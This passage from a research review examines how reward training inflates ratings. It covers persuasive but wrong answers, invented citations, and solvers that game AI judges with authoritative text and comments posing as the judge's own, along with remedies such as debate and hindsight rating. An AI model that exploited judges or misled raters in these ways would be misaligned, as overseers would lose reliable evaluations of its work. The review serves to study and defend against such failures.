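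The human measurements are sound. The evaluators saw complete passages, did not know which version of the model had written an answer, and had a financial reason to be right. Their false positive rates for these models rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. The experiment shows that training can unintentionally make a model better at convincing detached raters of wrong answers, but not that this normally happens when the model has the information it needs and the reward can detect some of its mistakes.

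Both reading results fit the selection formula, in which inflation makes up most of the gain in score when answers hardly differ in quality. With shortened passages, the model could do little to improve its accuracy, so it could earn a higher reward mainly by arguing better. With complete passages, it could also earn more by answering correctly. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often training includes questions that the model cannot answer and raters cannot check. Such questions are probably rare when the model has just read the passage they ask about, but more common among research problems or business forecasts, where nobody can easily supply the missing information.

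Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can reward misleading answers, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users. They doubt whether it happens to a similar extent in ordinary training on feedback from annotators, who are usually detached raters.

### Later experiments

Very few experiments since then have trained models on human ratings and measured both approval and true quality. The later studies each test part of the question, and none appears to have repeated Wen and colleagues' design with complete information and human evaluators at the end.

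The closest study is *RSI Arena*, from October 2026, in which ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. The researchers collected people's blind votes on the chatbots, gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and allowed three more days of training. Eight of the ten chatbots then did better in votes against a reference model, after adjustment for length and formatting. The median gain was 28 rating points, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%. On 12 tests of ability, the median improvement was only 2% of the gap between the base model's and the reference model's scores.

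Before the extra training, chatbots that did well on the tests also tended to do well in votes, with a correlation of 0.73. The changes in test scores and votes after the training were not clearly related, with a correlation of −0.19. This would be expected if the feedback mainly taught the chatbots to be more appealing. But with only ten chatbots, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5, and small changes are harder to measure than large differences between models.

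The chatbot that gained most went from an expected 23% of votes against the reference model to 45%, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Some of that gain was probably deserved, since 61 tokens is only about 45 words, too short for many questions. The test scores are also an imperfect measure of quality. Another chatbot lost 18 points on the scale where 100 is the full distance to the reference model, mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs could read.

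*RSI Arena* cannot provide a figure for added inflation. Its votes and tests cover different questions on different scales, and its voters included both recipients and detached raters. Each agent also had only a few hundred votes to learn from and could use them in any way, so optimisation pressure from the votes was weak.

*RLHS* (2025) measured satisfaction and true benefit in the same interactions, but its raters were the recipients themselves. People played customers who decided whether to buy a product, then immediately rated their satisfaction. When the model was trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with how much the customers benefited (p = 0.47). When it was trained on feedback that took later consequences into account, the correlation was significant (p = 0.0005), and customers benefited more. A developer could not have relied on the first model's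 ratings, although the lack of a significant correlation does not prove that they were uninformative.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the highest rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. In a marketplace setting, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and true statements chosen to give a false impression. The paper treats the rating as a measure of user satisfaction, so this is weak evidence about detached raters. It also counted misleading phrases rather than wrong answers, and an answer with vague qualifications can still be correct.

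The newest evidence comes from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which compared released base models, which have only learned to continue text, with released versions trained further to follow instructions or satisfy preferences. Across 900 questions about law, science and medicine, the rate of invented citations was 4.8% for the base models and 56.7% for the further trained ones. Asking the further trained models for citations raised the rate sharply, and much more than asking for a longer answer did.

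Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer that looked only at the surface features of citations and never checked whether the sources existed. It preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Raters who count references without opening them would make the same mistake. But no human raters took part, and the further training included more than learning from preferences. The trained models may have invented sources because they were better at following a request for citations. Naboulsi had predicted that invention would increase most where it was most tempting, but the data did not support this.

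Naboulsi thinks rewards may cause models to invent citations, but argues that proving this would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. Wen and colleagues did something similar for arguments and programs. When they replaced their imperfect rewards with true correctness, the models misled evaluators much less. The paper does not mention the shortening, so it is unclear whether the reading model in that run also saw only shortened passages. If it did, its improved accuracy would suggest that it could still learn something from them.

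## Which raters and procedures are harder to persuade

Developers usually need raters because they don't know the right answers themselves, so they can seldom reward correctness directly. But they can make raters harder to persuade by giving them more knowledge, time or sources, or by showing them an opponent's objections or how things turned out.

Even a partial improvement helps a lot. If a better procedure halves the effect of every persuasive feature on the score, the variance of generic persuasiveness falls from 0.36 to 0.09. In the selection example with 16 answers and detached raters, inflation then falls by 72%, from 0.55 to 0.15, and the gain in quality rises from 1.51 to 1.69. On the hard task, where the answers barely differ in quality, inflation falls by 56%, from 1.01 to 0.44. Inflation falls by more than half in both cases because persuasive answers gain fewer points and also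 win less often.

### Raters who know the subject

An expert can check some claims from memory. For example, someone who has sold coffee by subscription may find the 24-month figure implausible before opening the survey. The best evidence that expertise matters is still the contrast between SciArena, where researchers marked down citations that did not support the claim, and Search Arena, where the public rewarded irrelevant citations.

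Expertise seems to reduce the appeal of false or irrelevant content more than the appeal of presentation, such as length, which experts have no reason to check against what they know. Conference reviewers working in their own field still gave padded reviews higher scores, and PhD-level annotators still preferred longer answers.

The main drawback of using experts is that they are scarce. Zhao and colleagues began with 102 researchers and had 20,832 votes after about eight months, about half as many comparisons as Wen and colleagues used to train one reward model. SciArena's voters also get answers to their own research questions, whereas a company that wants experts to rate answers to other people's questions has to pay them. The company would probably get the most from these experts by sending them the highest-scoring answers, where selection concentrates inflated scores.

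### Pay for accuracy and more time to check

A bonus for correct verdicts gives raters a reason to check, but it may have to be surprisingly large. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source spent about a minute longer on the task and caught 12.8 percentage points more of the mistakes. If half the answers are wrong, and checking doesn't change verdicts on the right ones, that minute makes a rater correct 6.4 percentage points more often. At $18 an hour, the minute is worth about 31 cents. The bonus would have to be

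$0.31 / 0.064 ≈ $4.80

per correct verdict before the check paid for itself. If only one answer in ten were wrong, it would have to be about $24.

Real bonuses are often far smaller. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) paid judges that hourly rate plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $8 more for a confident correct verdict on a program than for a confident wrong one, but the evaluators still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Neither study compared raters with and without a bonus, so the effect of the money is unknown.

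More time should help most when raters have something to check but not enough time to finish checking it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, for example, had three minutes for a passage that takes about fifteen to read. Allowing fifteen minutes per answer would have cost five times as much. Nobody has repeated that experiment with a longer limit, and the closest test of checking effort used an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When they stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, the trained model learned to exploit the judge sooner.

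Raychev and colleagues found the opposite for short stories, where training against judges that reasoned first usually gave worse results. This may be because a mathematics solution contains steps that reasoning can verify and a story does not.

A trained model can also reduce how much checking a rater does, so raters given a generous time limit may not use it. During Kenton and colleagues' ordinary training run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the researchers had not changed the judge or its instructions.

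### Sources that the model did not choose

Links to real and relevant sources helped participants in Kim and colleagues' study reject wrong answers, but training a model for approval does not reward it for citing sources that contradict its answer.

A developer can take some of that choice away from the model. On SciArena, separate software searches a library of over 100 million abstracts and 11.7 million full papers, picks the 30 most relevant extracts and gives the same ones to both models. A model can still misuse an extract, but it has less opportunity to search for a page that suits its answer.

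Software could also take the rater straight to the relevant line. Kim and colleagues' figures implied about 16 minutes of checking for each additional mistake caught. If such a tool cut the extra time per answer from a minute to 15 seconds and raters caught just as many mistakes, that would fall to about four minutes. Kim and colleagues also suggest highlighting contradictions within an answer, but advise testing any such aid on users first. The difficulty with the coffee plan is that perhaps no public library holds good figures on how long coffee subscribers stay.

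### An opponent's argument

In debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them, so each has a reason to find the other's mistakes. An opponent of the coffee plan would point out that the survey covered software companies, and the rater would then have one claim to check instead of four steps to search. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong. Consultancy is close to what happens when a rater reads a persuasive answer with no opponent to challenge it.

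Early results on debate depended on who could see the evidence. Short debates about the QuALITY passages did not help judges in 2022. Debate beat consultancy in later experiments where the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not (Michael et al., 2023; Khan et al., 2024). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that this advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Part of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked, so debate should help less when raters already have the whole answer and its sources.

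*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people recruited online, without hiding any particular text from them. The participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. In the main debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

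Debate raised the share of people who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, where people could question a single AI, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the two groups started at different levels. They finished about nine points apart, which could be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each. Random guessing would score 50%, so people who had read a debate were still often wrong.

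Two simple ways of using raters' confidence improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups, giving more weight to confident raters, the groups chose correctly 65.3% of the time. Letting raters discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement. Keeping only verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75%, but discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts.

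### Persuasive style inside a debate

An opponent can expose a false claim, but the judge still has to weigh two pieces of persuasive writing. Liu and colleagues tested how much style matters in debates. Each of 369 people read one debate between two models about a detective story, without having read the story, and chose the culprit. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments in one of four ways: making them longer, adding professional-sounding jargon, building in logical fallacies or changing the order so that a favourable point came first. Some of the rewritten arguments supported the true culprit and others supported an innocent suspect. The models could interpret the story's facts but not invent any.

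Verdicts shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift is measured from a neutral starting point, so moving the same treatment from the innocent suspect's accuser to the culprit's accuser would change verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for the four treatments ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant by itself.

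The longer arguments also contained an additional reason, so the treatments were not purely stylistic. Liu and colleagues had also kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way. The result may therefore overstate the effect of an arbitrary change in style. Training would select in a similar way, though, because it also keeps whatever sways the judge.

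Debate reduces the part of generic persuasiveness that relies on nobody objecting. It removes the effect of style only if both sides' styles are equally persuasive.

It is also expensive with human judges. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 per session, which was meant to last 15 minutes and included a practice round and questionnaires. Wen and colleagues trained their general reward model on 39,000 verdicts, and collecting that many at Liu and colleagues' price would cost about $175,000.

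### When an AI judges the debate

AI judges are cheaper than human judges, but hearing from an opponent helps them less reliably. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model in each pair wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three pairs, adding the critic cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often it rejected correct ones. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

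The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and when the judge verified its objections. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the judge tended to summarise the objection as one more opinion. With only five pairs tested, these conditions are only a plausible hypothesis. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so a developer may not need several rounds.

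Debate may also be the wrong format for very weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative procedure did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger groups.

These experiments used debate only to judge existing answers. Kenton and colleagues also used it in training, where inflation can build up over time. One model played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that it was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

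With no critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver increasingly wrote text to influence the judge instead of solving the problem, including authoritative statements and comments written as if they were the judge's. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when a program rewarded the solver for matching the correct answer.

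The two-point difference at the peak matters less than what happened afterwards. A developer who lacks the right answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so may continue training well past that point. With debate, accuracy fell much less after the peak.

Two simpler remedies did worse than the ordinary method. Showing the judge two solutions side by side let the solver exploit the judge faster, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Debate worked only after the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Debate slowed training too, because half of each batch went to the critic.

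Related work by Wells and colleagues in 2026 had a less encouraging result. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate on an easier set of problems, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both studies used AI judges and mathematics problems, so they do not show how well people would judge a trained debater.

### Rating after the outcome

A rater who scores an answer immediately has to predict what will happen if someone follows it, and the answer can influence that prediction. *RLHS* describes a way around this called hindsight feedback, in which raters see an outcome before they score. The difference is which probabilities enter the score:

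immediate score = sum over outcomes of (probability the rater believes after reading × value of the outcome)

hindsight score = sum over outcomes of (probability given what the user does × value of the outcome)

Persuasive writing can raise the first score by changing the rater's beliefs, but it can raise the second only by changing what the user does, and then the score depends on whether the user's action was a good idea. In the coffee example, a rater convinced by the survey expects a profit of £56 per customer. A rater who learns that customers left after six months sees a loss of £16, even if the survey was convincing.

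Waiting for real outcomes can take months, so the researchers had a language model simulate them. An AI shopping assistant advised a simulated customer who had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The customer chose a product, and the simulated rater learned whether it met the requirement before comparing the assistant's answers. The researchers trained a second assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation.

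The researchers then tested the trained assistants on 200 people, who rated their satisfaction before and after learning what they had bought. True benefit was −1 for a product that did not meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
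| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings. Once people knew the outcome, the first assistant's rating dropped by 1.09 points, while the second's did not drop. The drop is a fairly direct measure of how inflated the first assistant's immediate rating was. The people were recipients, but the first assistant had learned to make false claims about products, which could mislead a detached rater just as easily. Hindsight should help detached raters even more, since they otherwise never find out what happened.

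The simulation in this experiment had a table of every product's true features, an advantage that is hard to reproduce. A simulator for the coffee plan would need to know how long coffee subscribers stay. If it had also learned the 24-month figure from software companies, it would simulate a success. The researchers point out that these errors do not depend on the assistant's wording, so the assistant cannot increase them by writing more persuasively. It could still earn a high score if its advice happened to match the simulator's mistakes. The researchers also say that the method needs further development for decisions with long chains of consequences.

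### AI models as raters

An AI judge is a detached rater, so any praise for the user is not aimed at it. It can still favour features that have little to do with quality, and these may differ from the features people favour.

Hou and colleagues had four open models judge SciArena's comparisons. When an answer's citations were one standard deviation more varied, its chance of winning rose by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points among the models, compared with 1.8 points among the researchers who had voted. The models couldn't see the sources, so they were rewarding the appearance of broad research. Two of the four also strongly preferred longer answers. Adding an instruction meant to counter this left at least 97% of all four models' decisions unchanged.

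The fourth model, the only one trained specifically to judge answers, showed almost no preference for length but marked down answers with many citations by 12.8 points per standard deviation. A panel of different models might cancel out preferences like these, which vary between models, but it would not remove the preference for varied citations that all four shared.

Carro and colleagues also found that using a mix of models mattered more than adding judges. Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When all the judges were copies of one model, they tended to move towards the majority view during discussion, and judges in a correct minority switched sides more often than those in an incorrect one. In seven-judge panels drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. These panels were artificial, because the researchers had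 instructed some judges to start from a false belief.

AI judges can also be too deferential. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, compare pairs of answers and then questioned their verdicts. The models changed 1% of their verdicts when the researchers only repeated the comparison, 49% when they argued for the rejected answer, and 74% when they claimed that experts disagreed with the judge. After the claims about experts, the models' agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48%.

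In a second test, the answer to argue for was chosen without regard to the judge's verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed after the challenge, and the changes did not favour the answer being argued for. This weakness to challenges matters only where something can reply to the judge after its verdict. Most training collects a single verdict, but a system that lets a model appeal its score would have this problem.

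Models also tend to favour their own work, as Ansari and colleagues found with anonymous medical answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) asked ten models to write something with a certain property and later judge whether it had that property. The more self-consistent models also repeated more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation across a small number of models, but it is a good reason not to treat self-consistency as a check of reliability.

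AI judges remain attractive because they can score thousands of answers cheaply. But when Zhao and colleagues tested AI judges on SciArena, the best one, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers who rated answers there only 65.1% of the time, while guessing would agree half the time. Newer models may do better.

### Why a reward model inherits its raters' weaknesses

A reward model learns whatever predicts its raters' choices. Suppose that two answers are equally good but one sounds more confident, and raters choose the confident one 60% of the time. Under the rule that converts scores into probabilities, the reward model fits this best by giving the confident answer a lead of

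log(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41 points

More ratings make this estimate more precise without making it smaller. Random errors leave no such lead, because they favour each answer equally often.

Better raters reduce the lead. If half the comparisons came from experts who chose the confident answer 45% of the time, the overall share would be 52.5% and the lead would be about 0.10 points.

However, a reward model that is given only the text of an answer cannot repeat the experts' checks. When an expert rejects the coffee plan after opening the survey, the reward model is trained on the rejection, but not on the fact that the survey was about software. It may score the next answer that cites an invented or irrelevant survey just as highly. To preserve the benefit of raters who can open sources, a developer has to give the reward model the same sources. Chandna and colleagues made a similar change when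 they repaired Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

### Results that a machine can check

A program can sometimes replace the rater's opinion. A proof checker tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, and a hidden test suite runs a program on inputs that the program's author has not seen. Neither considers how well the author explains the work, so confidence, length and citations don't raise the score. This removes almost all the variance in scores that comes from persuasive writing. The program that checked final answers produced the highest accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, and correctness rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing every test.

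Automated checks still have limits. A proof checker confirms the theorem as written, but a person still has to judge whether it is the theorem the user wanted. Tests cover a limited number of cases, and a model may learn to pass them without solving the general problem. A check on the final answer accepts a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Kenton and colleagues found a larger gap between training problems and new ones when the reward came from the answer checker than when it came from an AI judge, and they do not yet know why.

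The main difficulty is stating the task precisely enough for a program to check it, which is often impossible. No program can prove that the coffee business will succeed, but a spreadsheet can verify the arithmetic, which would let the rater spend the available time on the survey.

### Whether a capable system adapts to each check

One objection to all these remedies is that a system rewarded in training for passing a check will learn to pass it, possibly without giving better answers. Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer critiques when length swayed the judge, and invented quotations from the solution it was attacking when the judge was weaker. Elasky and colleagues report that debate worked best of the four kinds of oversight Engels and colleagues compared in 2025, but that all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its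 Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 review of OpenAI's latest model, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, though this is his impression and not a measurement.

Checks differ in how much harder they make it to write a convincing error. If developers tell raters to ignore a confident tone, a model can easily drop the tone and try something else. If developers require the survey's original data, a model making a false claim has to invent a data set that agrees with the rest of its answer, while a model making a true claim only has to attach the file.

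Repeated checks can widen this difference quickly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure that accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. Suppose that each check passes a false claim at most 30% of the time and a true one 98% of the time. Over five checks,

- a false claim passes at most 0.30⁵ ≈ 0.2% of the time
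- a true claim passes 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of the time

The limit must hold regardless of what happened earlier in the conversation, because a model's answers can influence which question the rater asks next. Five raters who all trust the same irrelevant survey do not provide five checks in this sense.

Experiments by Kenton and colleagues give the reply some support. They instructed the solver to give wrong answers and then trained it as before. It soon ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver without it. The researchers suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. Without a critic, the same solver later learned to exploit the judge, whose verdicts were more reliable when a critic was present. Critics may also improve along with the systems they criticise. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier research found that larger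 models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics.

All this assumes that the model can find the right answer. When it cannot, a stricter check lowers the reward for wrong answers, but the model has no better answer to give unless raters also give credit for "I don't know."
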